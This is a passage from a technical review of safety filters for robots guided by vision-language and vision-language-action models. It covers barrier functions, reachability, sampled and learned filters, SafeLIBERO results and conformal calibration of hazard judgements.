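For a knife, Brunke and colleagues use forbidden regions and caution, and they apply both to a point at the end of the arm, but the danger is at the blade. If the tip is 20 cm from that point, turning the gripper at 2 rad/s moves the tip at 0.4 m/s even if the gripper stays in place. A speed cap for a knife should therefore apply to the tip: ‖v + ω × r‖ ≤ v_max, where v and ω are the gripper's velocity and angular velocity, and r is the vector from the gripper to the tip.

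The direction of the blade needs a limit too. Let b and p be unit vectors, b along the blade and p from the knife towards a person, and let φ be the smallest permitted angle between them. Then h = cos φ − b·p is negative when the angle is smaller than φ. With φ = 60°, h is −0.5 for a blade that points straight at the person and 0.33 for one that points 80° away. Because p changes as the person walks, the barrier condition also needs the extra term for moving boundaries. The output formats described earlier have no field for either limit, although Huang and colleagues' limit on the gripper's axis could keep a blade pointing down.

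For a fragile object, "handle with care" becomes a range of grip forces, F_slip ≤ F ≤ F_break. The object slips below this range and breaks above it. The robot has to choose its first grip force before it touches the object. *PhysQuantAgent* (2026) uses a VLM to estimate the object's mass from images for this purpose. In *Exp-Force*, Shang, Huang and colleagues (2026) have a VLM predict the force directly, using one image from a camera on the robot's wrist.

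Shang and colleagues tested 30 objects, five times each. Without examples, the model's force was appropriate in 63% of grasps, too high in 34% and too low in 3%. They counted a force as too high if it was more than three times the minimum needed to lift the object, or more than 4 N above that minimum, so not all of these grasps caused damage. A champagne glass needed 1.0 N, but the model's estimates ranged from 3.6 to 7.0 N. The model typically guessed a friction coefficient and applied a textbook formula for rigid surfaces, but the robot's soft fingers gripped much better than that formula predicts.

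When the researchers gave the model seven measured grasps of similar objects, 87% of its forces were appropriate and only 1% were too high, but the share that were too low rose to 11%. This is a good tradeoff if the robot can feel an object slipping and tighten its grip, which in their tests rescued every grasp that was too weak.

These estimates concern F_slip, but a filter that protects the glass also needs F_break, which the tests did not measure. Lifting the glass with an upward acceleration of 3 m/s² raises the force needed to hold it by about 30%, so a robot that grips gently must also accelerate gently. Feng and colleagues leave fragile objects and force limits to future work.

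### Limits that depend on the past

Some limits depend on what has already happened. A pan on a hotplate may be safe now and too hot a minute later without having moved. If the filter receives the temperature T, the constraint is easy to write, for example h = 72 − T for a limit of 72 °C. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested learned filters that received camera images instead. The robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. A filter with colour and infrared cameras lifted the pan in all 20 trials. One trained and run on colour images alone failed to lift it in 85% of trials.

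The same researchers had a robot tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A model with only colour images put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the motions that caused one. With a touch sensor in the gripper, it made this mistake once in 50 trials. After the researchers adjusted the alarm thresholds to limit spills, the robot with touch could tip an empty bottle in 60% of trials, compared with 18% for the one without. Without touch, the system therefore either misses more spills or blocks more harmless tilts.

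Other limits depend on the order of events. A knife that has cut raw chicken must not touch the salad until someone has washed the knife. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences, expresses this as "not X until Y". *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) builds a safety filter for such rules. The filter assigns a value to the whole history of states instead of the current state alone, so the same knife position above the salad can be unsafe before washing and safe afterwards. It passes a command if the robot can still satisfy the rule after carrying it out, and otherwise substitutes the best available action.

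A formal "until" also requires Y to happen eventually, which the filter does not ensure. If the robot can wash the knife at any time, the filter always lets it wait one more step, so it may never wash the knife. This does no harm to the salad, since the dirty knife never touches it. The filter does guarantee the full rule if every "until" has a deadline, as So and colleagues prove. Their demonstrations, in a simulated grid and with a small drone flying between grid cells, used rules written by people, such as fetching a key before going through a door.

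In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, one learned filter instead receives different text constraints as the task progresses. A simpler design for the knife records in the robot's state whether the knife is "contaminated" or "clean", and activates the region around the salad only while it is "contaminated". The vision-language model then has to recognise the events that change this value. The model cannot have seen what happened before the robot picked up the knife, so the value should start at "contaminated".

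## Choosing and running the filter

Once a constraint is in mathematical form, the filter often has to start enforcing it while the robot is moving. For example, a user may tell a robot halfway across a room to keep off the rug, or the vision-language model may recognise a spill that has just come into view. The main types of filter differ in how quickly they can add a new constraint and in what they do when they find no safe command.

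### Adding a constraint during operation

To add a constraint to a CBF filter, the program adds one inequality to the optimisation problem, and the next command has to satisfy it. Brunke and colleagues' system solves the problem 45 times a second, so the delay is at most 22 ms. Extra inequalities add little computing time. The filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) checks five parts of an arm against a hazard, which takes no more than 2.2 ms in 99% of steps on a laptop processor.

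The filter is this fast because it checks only the current state. Brunke and colleagues assume that the arm reaches any commanded joint velocity immediately, which is reasonable for a slow arm with good motor control. A heavy or fast robot must stay within the smaller region from which it can still brake, and an engineer can't derive that region in advance for a rug the user has just mentioned.

HJ reachability computes that region, but every new constraint outdates the old solution. Santos and colleagues save time by starting the new computation from the previous value function V. Adding a forbidden region can only lower V, and only in states from which the robot might be unable to avoid the new region, so most of the grid is already correct. In their timing test, the update still took 3 seconds for a wheeled robot with three state variables (its position on the floor and its heading). The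 robot's top speed was 1 m/s, so it could cover 3 m while still relying on the old V, which treats the rug as free floor. A designer can reduce this risk by making the robot stop or crawl during the update.

Feng and colleagues avoid the long computation by sampling. At each step, their filter generates 50 random command sequences, simulates each over a short horizon and scores it by the smallest safety margin l along the path. It then generates another 50 around the best one. A new constraint changes only l, so it applies from the next step. Random sampling can miss a safe path, so the filter starts each search from the previous step's best sequence to make this less likely.

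They tested two ways of using the score. The simpler filter passes the nominal command if the predicted margin stays above 0.25, and otherwise switches to the best sampled sequence. It takes 2 ms on average. The smoother one tries 25 alternative commands, discards those that reduce the margin too quickly and picks the one closest to the nominal command, which takes 10 ms. With their rate of 5 per second and 20 control steps a second, a margin of 0.40 m may fall by a quarter, to 0.30 m, in one step. (The published condition omits the length of the step. Taken literally, it would let the margin become negative.)

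The threshold of 0.25 is the robot's radius in metres, which makes sense as a clearance. But the simpler filter also applies it to speed limits, so it intervenes when the robot's speed is within 0.25 m/s of the cap. With a cap of 0.3 m/s, it would intervene whenever the robot moved faster than 0.05 m/s. This may be one reason the smoother filter worked better for instructions such as "move slowly near the bed".

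The learned filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* needs only a new sentence to change its constraint, provided the constraint is of a kind it was trained on. A neural network called a critic receives the camera images, the text of the constraint and a proposed command. It estimates the smallest margin the robot will encounter if it executes that command and then acts as safely as it can. If the estimate is too low, the filter looks for a similar command with a higher estimate. Training one such filter on only a few kinds of constraint, such as "avoid the wine bottle", took three to five days on a data-centre graphics processor. A different kind of constraint, such as a speed limit, would require further training.

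The learned filter is also the slowest to run. Processing the images and text takes about 42 ms, which nearly fills the 50 ms available at 20 commands a second. The version in the main experiments also compares up to 200 alternative commands, which brings the total to about 220 ms. The simulator waited for the filter to finish, but a real arm can't. Without the comparison, the filter takes 43 ms, but the robot then completed the stack in a three-block task in 33% of runs instead of 52%.

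| | CBF optimisation | HJ reachability | Sampled prediction | Learned filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new constraint requires | One more inequality | A new value function | A new margin l | A sentence of a familiar kind |
| Time needed | Up to 22 ms | 3 s in one test | 2 or 10 ms | 43 or 220 ms |
| Looks ahead | No | Indefinitely | Over a short horizon | As far as training taught it |
| If it finds no safe command | The solver returns an error | Best evasive command | Safest sampled sequence | Average evasive command |
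| Formal guarantee | If h suits the robot's dynamics and a solution always exists | Once the update is complete | None | None |

The times for the first three filters exclude querying the model and locating the object, which together often take longer than the filter itself. The learned filter's times include processing the images and text. For a slow arm, a CBF filter is a sensible default because it is fast and an engineer can inspect every inequality. Sampled prediction suits wheeled robots that need room to brake and often receive new instructions. HJ reachability gives stronger assurance if the robot has few state variables and the constraints seldom change. A learned filter is worth considering when nobody can write down h, but the results below are too weak for it to be the only protection.

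### When no command satisfies every constraint

Constraints that are reasonable on their own can still conflict. Suppose a hand moves along a line between the forbidden region above a laptop and a glass vase. After a late map update, the hand is 2 cm inside the laptop's region, and the vase's boundary is 3 cm away in the direction of retreat. With α(h) = 2h for both constraints, the hand must retreat at 4 cm/s or more and may approach the vase at up to 6 cm/s, so any speed from 4 to 6 cm/s satisfies both.

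Suppose the model returns "caution" for the vase, and the program uses α(h) = 0.5h for it. The speed limit towards the vase falls to 1.5 cm/s, and no command meets both conditions, so the problem is infeasible. A safe gap of 1 cm still remains between the two regions, so the conflict comes entirely from the speeds the filter requires.

One remedy is to give one of the constraints slack, which lets the filter violate it for a penalty. If the laptop's constraint has slack and the vase's does not, the hand retreats at the speed that the vase's constraint allows. After about 1.6 seconds, it is close enough to the gap to meet both conditions again. The designer has to decide which constraint gets slack, normally the one whose violation does less harm. None of the three output formats compared earlier has a field for this priority, so the program needs a fixed ranking or has to ask the model another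 question.

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) uses slack to settle conflicts between safety and the task. Its filter includes progress along the policy's intended path as a constraint and allows slack only in that constraint, so the arm falls behind on its task instead of giving up clearance. That slack does not help when two safety constraints conflict.

Some conflicts come from the user. Feng and colleagues instruct their language model to request clarification when instructions contradict each other, as when "avoid the carpet" is followed by "stay on the carpet". But "stay 1 m from the sofa" and "stay 1 m from the table" conflict only where the two are less than 2 m apart. The language model has no map, so the filter detects this conflict only when the robot reaches the gap.

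When the problem is infeasible, Agarwal and Raghunathan's program sends the policy's original command to the arm and logs the event, which removes the protection just when the constraints are tightest. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stops the gripper instead. Stopping is usually safer, but an abrupt stop can spill a full cup, and stopping doesn't help if a person is walking into the arm.

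A filter can also find a safe command at every step and still keep the robot from finishing its task. If the policy keeps steering a cup straight at the column above the laptop, the closest permitted command may be to stand still in front of it. Tabbara and colleagues saw their simulated arm jitter in front of obstacles because its nominal controller followed a fixed plan and never searched for a way around them. When two obstacles stood close together, the filter sometimes steered the arm away from one and into the other. The nominal policy therefore needs to account for the constraints too, to plan a detour.

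### When a new constraint already contains the robot

When a robot is already inside a forbidden region, the barrier condition requires it to move back out. Wilkinson and colleagues rely on this whenever their arm picks something up. They treat a held object as part of the arm, so a bottle standing on a table is in contact with an obstacle as soon as the gripper closes. This violates their safety proof's assumption that the object starts clear of its surroundings, but the filter moves the object back into the safe set. Putting the bottle down is harder because the filter then has to allow the contact that it normally prevents.

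Santos and colleagues tested late constraints by telling a simulated robot, after 6, 9 or 12 seconds of driving, to avoid a floor mat and weights. The filter kept the robot out of the area when the instruction came at 6 or 9 seconds. At 12 seconds, the robot was too close to avoid the area completely, so the filter chose the command that would get it out fastest. A planner with the same information but no filter already failed at 9 seconds, because it slowed the robot down but could not turn it sharply enough.

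Feng and colleagues' score is the smallest margin along the whole path, including the starting point. If the robot is 0.3 m inside a region, a path that leads straight out therefore scores −0.3, the same as standing still. When the simpler filter falls back on the best sampled sequence, the score doesn't favour leaving over staying put. Omitting the starting point would fix this, since the sequence that moves outwards fastest would then score highest. Tabbara and colleagues train their critic with a similar minimum, so it may also fail to distinguish a quick exit from no exit.

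### Trials of complete systems

Brunke and colleagues combined three tabletop scenes with different held objects (a sponge, a cup of water, a candle, a knife or nothing) to get eight test cases. For each method, an operator steered the arm five times per case, giving 40 trajectories. Averaged over the eight cases, the arm violated a constraint in 46% of time steps without a filter, 30% with a geometric filter and 0% with the semantic filter.

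The researchers counted only violations of constraints that their own system had generated, so the last figure reflects the enforcement step alone. Even for that step, zero failures in 40 trajectories are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 7% of trajectories. To test the whole system, people would need to write the correct constraints beforehand, without seeing the model's answers.

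In a smaller user study, people steering the arm completed 132 bottle transports an hour with the filter and 120 without it. They broke constraints 0% of the time with the filter and 5% of the time without it. The filter also worked with learned policies in a real kitchen, where it stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove. The kitchen tests covered five tasks with five trials each.

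Santos and colleagues compared four systems in two simulated homes. Two knew only the obstacles in the robot's ordinary map, and two also received the user's instruction. Within each pair, one had a safety filter and the other relied on its planner alone. All but the filter without the instruction were also tested in a real scene with caution tape. Only the filter with the instruction respected every constraint. The planner with the instruction collided with something in the home gym and in the real scene, and drove over the rug in the other simulated home, so giving a planner the right constraint was not enough. The detour in the real scene increased the travel time from 17.6 to 26.2 seconds. The researchers report one yes-or-no result per system and scene, which shows that the method can work but not how often it fails.

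Feng and colleagues ran the largest of these navigation trials, with 22 instructions and five runs each. The robot satisfied the semantic constraints in 107 of 110 runs (93–100%, depending on the type of instruction), compared with about 35 for a filter that used only geometry. The simulator supplied perfect positions and noise-free camera images. The planner also had access to the forbidden regions, so the result reflects both the planner and the filter.

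| Type of instruction | Runs | Constraint respected | Goal also reached safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not go beneath an object | 25 | 100% | 92% |
| Keep a distance | 10 | 100% | 80% |
| Move slowly near or on something | 30 | 93% | 90% |
| Two constraints at once | 15 | 93% | 73% |
| Vague warnings | 10 | 100% | 60% |

For exclusion zones, such as a swimming pool, the robot respected the constraint in all 20 runs but ran out of time in two. With the vague warnings "be extra careful near stairs" and "fruits can fall from the trees", the robot never violated the resulting constraints, but it failed to reach its goal in time in four of the ten runs. In two of these, the forbidden region was too large, and in the other two the filter kept overriding the planner although a path existed. Ten runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere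 from about 26% to 88%. Still, it is plausible that vague warnings cause more timeouts, because a model given no definition of "careful" will tend to set wide margins.

Tabbara and colleagues' vision-based filter was much less effective. In the first of their simulated tasks, an arm moves a block to a goal while avoiding one or two named objects. The filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 76% to 46%, but successful runs fell from 100% to 40%. In the second task, the arm wipes a dirty patch on a table. The share of runs with a collision fell from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt wiped fell from 62% to 6%. With 50 runs per method, the drop in collisions in the wiping task is a difference of six runs, which chance could explain.

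Better perception would solve only part of the problem. When the filter had the exact positions of all objects, the collision rate in the wiping task fell to 48%, but the arm still wiped only 9% of the dirt. In the first task, exact positions left the collision rate at 46% and raised success to 60%.

The filter responds to the text. In scenes with one named and one harmless object, the researchers steered the arm towards each in turn. In the block task, the arm touched the harmless object in 74% of runs and the named one in 26%. With objects that were new to the filter, it touched the harmless one in 60% of runs and the named one in 52%, so the difference almost disappeared. The results were better for constraints on order. Without the filter, a controller that always reached for the nearest block never stacked three blocks in the required order, but with the filter it picked up only correct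 blocks in 80% of runs.

### Filters for vision-language-action models

Most of the work on safety filters for VLAs uses π0.5 as the nominal policy and tests it on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark that *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced for this purpose. It contains simulated household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, with an obstacle either next to the target or in the arm's path. There are 32 scenes with 50 runs each. Without a filter, π0.5 avoids collisions in fewer than one run in five.

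Hu and colleagues' filter, AEGIS, starts with a vision-language model that takes the task and an image of the scene and identifies the object most likely to be in the way. An open-vocabulary detector locates that object in the image, and depth cameras supply its points in space. AEGIS then fits an ellipsoid around the points and uses another for the gripper. Finally, a CBF filter keeps a plane between the two ellipsoids. Because it has a single constraint, the CBF filter adds only 0.36 ms to each control step.

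AEGIS raised the share of collision-free runs from 18.7% to 77.9% when the policy could move the gripper but not turn it, and from 17.1% to 68.9% when it could do both. The share of completed tasks also rose, from 50.9% to 68.1% in the first setting, because a toppled obstacle often blocks the target.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the model names the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose the gripper and the obstacle. The remaining collisions occur when one of these assumptions fails or when the unguarded forearm hits something. The method itself can break the second assumption, because it removes noise by discarding the 20% of points farthest from the object's centre. On a tall bottle, those points can include the neck, so the ellipsoid no longer encloses the whole bottle and the proof doesn't apply.

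AEGIS corrects a command only after the VLA has produced it. This can push the arm into positions that rarely occurred in the VLA's training data, where the policy may behave erratically. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, apply the constraints while π0.5 is still generating its actions. The model starts with random numbers and refines them in ten rounds into a sequence of ten actions. After each round, the program predicts where these actions would take the gripper and computes its clearance B_j from the obstacle at every step j, minus a safety margin of 1 cm. If necessary, it makes the smallest correction to the sequence that satisfies

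B_j ≥ (1 − γ)B_(j−1), with γ = 0.9

A clearance of 10 cm can therefore shrink to 1 cm in one step but not to zero. The model continues refining the corrected sequence, so later actions can adapt to the detour.

English and colleagues' method avoided collisions in 82.81% of runs and completed 81.62% of tasks. The comparison with AEGIS is not quite fair, because their method took the obstacles' positions from the simulator while AEGIS had to estimate them from images. The results on long tasks are more informative. The two methods avoided collisions about equally often on these tasks (82.5% and 79.6%), but English and colleagues' method completed 76.8% of them and AEGIS completed 43.8%. Their method's earlier and smaller corrections probably account for much of that gap.

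Both methods protect only the gripper, whereas Wilkinson and colleagues protect the whole arm and any object it holds. They compute a smooth barrier function from a 3D map by solving Poisson's equation, as described earlier for maps with many obstacles. They enforce it at many points on the arm's surface and enlarge every obstacle by the spacing between the points to cover the gaps. On SafeLIBERO, their filter raised the share of collision-free runs from 23.1% to 91.2%, the highest of these methods.

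| Filter | Obstacles it knows | Protected parts | Runs without collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues (AEGIS) | One, named by a VLM and located with cameras | Gripper | 77.9% |
| English and colleagues | Positions from the simulator | Gripper | 82.8% |
| Park and colleagues | Everything except the target | Gripper | About 73% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | 3D map | Whole arm and held object | 91.2% |

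Park and colleagues designed their filter for moving obstacles, but their figure in the table is the average over the static scenes. A VLM is too slow to identify obstacles at every step, so they get this information from the VLA. A VLA contains attention heads, which determine how strongly each part of the image influences the result. The researchers found one head in π0.5 that consistently gives the most weight to the object the robot is about to reach for. The program reads this head in 0.8 ms, removes that object from the list of obstacles and keeps the gripper away from everything else. If no object clearly stands out, it treats them all as obstacles.

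In scenes with moving obstacles, Park and colleagues' method had an average collision rate of 27%, compared with 71% for a filter that located the obstacle only at the start. In static scenes, the simpler filter did somewhat better (21% against 27%), but it received the obstacle's exact position from the simulator. Park and colleagues' complete program takes 49 of the 50 ms available per step. Their filter prevents accidental contact, but if the VLA reaches for the wrong object, such as a knife when the user asked for a spoon, the filter removes the knife from the list of obstacles and does not prevent the mistake.

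Agarwal and Raghunathan extend AEGIS to moving hazards, with five ellipsoids covering the gripper, wrist and forearm. An image-tracking program updates the hazard's position every five steps, or four times a second, without calling a neural network again. At the test speed of 5 cm/s, the hazard moves 1.25 cm between updates. Across six kinds of motion, collisions fell from 66% to 27% of runs. On a real arm, contact with the hazard fell from 11 of 16 runs to 3 of 16. The barrier condition leaves out the hazard's velocity, so the researchers present these reductions as experimental results, not as a guarantee.

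### Semantic limits and collision avoidance

The five VLA filters only prevent collisions. AEGIS and its extension to moving hazards use a vision-language model only to decide which object the arm must not touch. None of the five would stop a robot from carrying a full cup above a laptop, as long as the cup stayed clear of it.

Brunke and colleagues' filter covers the widest range of semantic limits for a robot arm. It uses constraints to enforce forbidden regions and caution near objects, and it penalizes rotation. Feng and colleagues' filter handles regions, distances and speed limits for a wheeled robot, while the filter by Santos and colleagues handles only regions on the floor. Tabbara and colleagues' filter accepts free text, but they tested it only on avoiding objects and picking up blocks in a given order.

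Some semantic limits would be easy to add to the VLA filters. If AEGIS extended the laptop's points upwards before fitting the ellipsoid, as Brunke and colleagues do, the same filter would keep the gripper out of the space above the laptop. Wilkinson and colleagues could mark that space as occupied in their map, though only while the robot holds something that can spill. A limit on tilt would be harder to add to English and colleagues' method, which corrects the gripper's position but not its orientation. Park and colleagues would need separate rules for the target, because their filter drops all constraints on an object once the robot reaches for it, and a robot that has to touch a wine glass to pick it up should still approach it slowly.

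## Calibrating the model's uncertainty with conformal prediction

A vision-language model can give a probability when it judges whether the space above a laptop is safe, but answers it gives with 90% probability are not necessarily right 90% of the time. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses held-out examples to turn such probabilities into a threshold with a known error rate. These examples have known correct answers and were not used to train the model or adjust its prompt.

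### From ranked scores to a threshold

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has three steps:

1. Choose a score that is high when the model does badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.
2. Calculate the score for each of N held-out cases and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For a permitted error rate ε, take the score in position k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up.

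With 99 cases and an error rate of 5%, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

The guarantee follows from counting. Suppose the new case is exchangeable with the 99 held-out ones, which means that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely and nothing statistical marks out the new one. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. In 95 of those positions it is no higher than the threshold, so

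P(new score ≤ threshold) ≥ 0.95

The probability can exceed 95% if some scores are equal. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) notes that the result holds for any distribution of scores. It doesn't require an accurate model either.

Conformal prediction needs enough calibration cases for the chosen error rate. With 19 cases and a 5% error rate, the threshold is the highest score. With 18 cases, the threshold would be the 19th-lowest score, which doesn't exist, so it is set to infinity and the program has to treat every answer as possible. An error rate of 1% requires at least 99 cases, and 0.1% requires at least 999.

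### From an uncertain answer to a larger forbidden region

Suppose a program queries a VLM about whether it is unsafe to carry a cup of water above an open laptop, and reads off the probabilities of "unsafe" and "safe". People have already labelled 99 similar questions, and the score for each is one minus the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. The 95th smallest score is 0.80, so the program keeps every answer with a probability of at least 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. These answers form the prediction set, which contains the correct answer in at least 95% of new cases.

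| Probability of "unsafe" | Prediction set | Space above the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Unsafe | Forbidden |
| 0.30 | Unsafe, safe | Forbidden |
| 0.10 | Safe | Allowed |

The middle row shows the effect of calibration. A program that took the likelier answer would allow the cup over the laptop, but the calibrated program cannot rule out "unsafe", so it forbids that space. When the program can't rule out either answer, it can also ask a person. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) explores this use for a robot's choice of action.

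The same method can set the size of a region. Suppose the possible answers are "no restriction" (probability 0.05), "the column above the laptop" (0.70) and "the column plus 10 cm on every side" (0.25). If the calibrated cut-off for this question is also 0.20, the set contains the last two answers. The filter uses the wider column, which protects the laptop whichever of the two is right. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with object labels. If a robot must stay 1 m from trees and 3 m from cars, and the set for a map cell contains both labels, the planner keeps 3 m away.

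A badly calibrated model makes the robot less useful but does not break the guarantee. If the model is often confidently wrong, the threshold rises, more sets contain "unsafe", and the filter keeps the robot out of more space. Adjusting the prompt until the model does well on the held-out cases does break the guarantee, because those cases are then easier for the model than new ones.

### An average over similar cases

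The 5% is an average over new cases, not a limit for each one. Suppose nine in ten kitchens are well lit and the calibrated VLM errs on 1% of questions there, but on 41% in the remaining, dark kitchens. The average is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%, so the guarantee holds, although it is of almost no use in a dark kitchen. Error rates can also differ by hazard, for example low for spills and high for fire, while the average stays at 5%.

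The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, but a designer has only one, which may happen to contain easy cases. With 99 independent cases, the rule's true error rate will usually be between about 2% and 10%. More cases narrow this range, but they don't make the rule more reliable in the dark kitchen.

A better score can make a robot more cautious where it needs to be. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025), in *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, trained a small network to set a robot's clearance based on features such as the width of the passage. In simulations with faulty sensors, the robot reached its goal in 91.5% of runs, compared with 87.8% for a single calibrated clearance, and its detours added 4.5% to the path length instead of 12.2%. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from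 Semantic Images* (2026) similarly adjusts the uncertainty about a robot's motion based on what its camera shows. Kumar and colleagues' guarantee still holds only on average, so a separate guarantee for dark kitchens requires a calibration set of dark kitchens.

### A separate threshold for missed hazards

A threshold set on pooled safe and unsafe cases can hide missed hazards, just as overall accuracy can. If only 4 of the 99 held-out cases are unsafe, the 95 safe ones can fill the first 95 positions in the ranking, so the hazards don't affect the threshold. A model that always answers "safe" with full confidence then meets the 5% target while missing every hazard.

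Calibrating only on unsafe cases fixes this. The designer collects 99 pairings that people have judged unsafe and records the VLM's probability of "unsafe" for each. The 95th smallest score now corresponds to the fifth-lowest probability. If that probability is 0.12, the program forbids the space whenever the VLM's probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.12, and on average it misses at most 5% of hazards of this kind.

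This rule does not limit spurious constraints. The designer has to measure those on harmless pairings, and may find that a threshold of 12% puts half the table off limits. The rule also covers only the questions the program sends to the model, so it does not account for a laptop that the detector misses. Errors in locating the laptop and enforcing the constraint add to the 5%.

### Errors over a whole episode

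A robot relies on many such judgements. If each of 200 decisions has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%. The table with 17 objects described earlier takes 222 questions, so 200 is a realistic number. Errors in one room are rarely independent, so the true chance may be much lower, but we cannot calculate how much lower from a guarantee for single decisions.

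One solution is to divide the permitted error equally among the 200 decisions. To keep the chance of any error below 5%, each decision may have an error rate of at most 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration cases.

Scoring whole episodes requires far fewer calibration samples. The designer runs complete episodes, such as clearing a table, and keeps only the highest score from each. If the highest score is below a threshold, so are all the others, so a threshold that 95% of these maxima fall below leaves 95% of new episodes free of errors. Nineteen episodes are enough in principle. The episodes must be exchangeable, but decisions within an episode can depend on each other in any way. To control missed hazards, the designer takes the maximum over only the real hazards in each episode.

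Scoring whole episodes is more cautious than pooling individual steps, because one difficult moment determines the score of the whole episode. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) compared the two methods on navigation policies that follow written directions through buildings, with a target error rate of 10%. For one policy, pooling steps gave prediction sets that averaged 2.6 moves and contained the correct next move in 85.4% of steps, short of the 90% target. Scoring episodes raised this to 96.5%, but the sets averaged 6.7 moves, often too many to give much guidance on where to go. In a safety filter, the corresponding result would be a robot with few places left to move.

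### Calibrated alarms in robot experiments

Feldman and colleagues built an alarm from very little human feedback. A person watches simulated drone flights and stops each one when it looks unsafe. The program stores the drone's state at that moment, and raises an alarm in later flights when the drone comes within a distance r of any stored state. To set r, it measures the distance from each stored state to its nearest stored neighbour and takes the kth distance in order of size. The researchers prove that the program can reuse the stored states this way without holding any back for calibration, which matters when there are only 25.

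The alarm checks every state, but the guarantee applies to the whole flight. If an unsafe flight raises no alarm, the alarm also missed the state in which the person would have stopped the flight, and calibration limits how often that happens. In one test, the drone's controller did not know where the obstacles were and crashed in 52% of demonstrations. With 25 stored crashes and a permitted miss rate of 20%, none of 50 new flights ended in a collision, although the alarm went off often. The method also worked on camera images. A person stopped 45 of 200 simulated flights that seemed about to miss a gate, and the alarm's average miss rate on new flights stayed below the chosen limit.

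In the experiment with the opaque bottle, Kim and colleagues calibrated a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change if the robot takes given actions. They collected 50 motions that spilled rice and recorded the highest spill probability the model predicted for each. For a permitted miss rate of 12%, the threshold is the sixth-lowest of the 50 probabilities. It was 0.24 for the model with a touch sensor and 0.02 for the model with colour images alone.

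Each system spilled rice in seven of 50 new trials with a full bottle, or 14%, which is consistent with the target. Calibration had therefore brought a good and a poor predictor to the same miss rate, but they still differed in their false alarms with an empty bottle.

*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi et al., 2026) applies calibration to vision-language-action models (VLAs). Some systems have a VLA generate several candidate actions and execute the one that a scoring program ranks highest, which doesn't help if all the candidates are unsafe. BOKBO adds a small network that predicts whether the chosen action will exceed a force limit, which is set separately for each task from expert demonstrations. The robot abstains when the predicted risk is above a calibrated threshold. In simulated pick-and-place tasks with a permitted violation rate of 5%, the share of executed actions that exceeded the limit fell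 from 8.6% to 3.1%, and the robot still executed 80% of its decisions.

An ordinary threshold without a guarantee did almost as well on average, at 3.4%, but was less reliable. Over repeated random splits of the data, its rate reached 14.3%, compared with 6.1% for BOKBO.

BOKBO's guarantee has a gap because its theorem is about the share of executed decisions that are unsafe, while its calibration formula limits the share of all decisions that are both executed and unsafe. If the robot executes 80% of decisions, a 5% limit on unsafe executions as a share of all decisions allows 5/0.8 = 6.25% of executed decisions to be unsafe. A robot that refused 42% of decisions at random would reduce unsafe executions from 8.6% to 5% of all decisions, but 8.6% of the decisions it executed would still be unsafe. In the experiments with the trained predictor, the unsafe share of executed decisions stayed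 within 5% in 86% of the random splits.

The results depended heavily on the choice of score. Disagreement among the candidate actions, an intuitive measure of uncertainty, mostly reflected the random noise that the researchers had added to create the candidates (correlation 0.98). It had almost no correlation with unsafe force, and using it as the score kept the rate within 5% in only 12% of splits.

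### Changed homes

All these results assume that the new cases resemble the calibration cases. A robot calibrated in one set of homes and used in another breaks this assumption. Feliren and colleagues found that when calibration and test routes came from the same pool, the share of routes without an error was on average within 0.2 percentage points of the target. In new buildings, that share fell below the target in five of six conditions.

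Singh and colleagues varied several conditions after calibration, with a permitted rate of 5%:

| Change | Splits within the limit | Median unsafe share of executed actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 2.7% |
| New objects | 78% | 3.8% |
| Different set of tasks | 79% | 4.4% |
| More noise in the actions | 34% | 8.7% |
| Ketchup task left out of training | 42% | 9.4% |

Moderate changes did limited harm, but a hard new task or noisier actions pushed the rate above the limit. Ketchup was difficult even with training, with a rate of 6.1%. A predictor trained on one VLA also worked poorly on another. Kim and colleagues did not test other containers or contents, and their threshold has no guarantee in those cases.

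*CoSMO* recalibrates while the robot moves. For each map cell, it keeps a set of possible object labels and uses the largest clearance that any of them requires. A larger model or a person supplies the correct labels after a delay. If a set omitted the correct label, later sets become larger; if it included the label, they become slightly smaller. With a target error rate of 10%, one error offsets nine correct sets, so the long-run rate settles near 10% even as the rooms change. On a four-legged robot, the most likely label was right in 58% of cases, while the sets contained the right label in 90.7%. In 2,195 simulated episodes, the share that ended with a violated clearance was 25.5% with geometry alone, 13.1% with the most likely label and 9.8% with label sets. The extra caution reduced the share of completed episodes from 18.4% with the most likely label to 13.8% with label sets.

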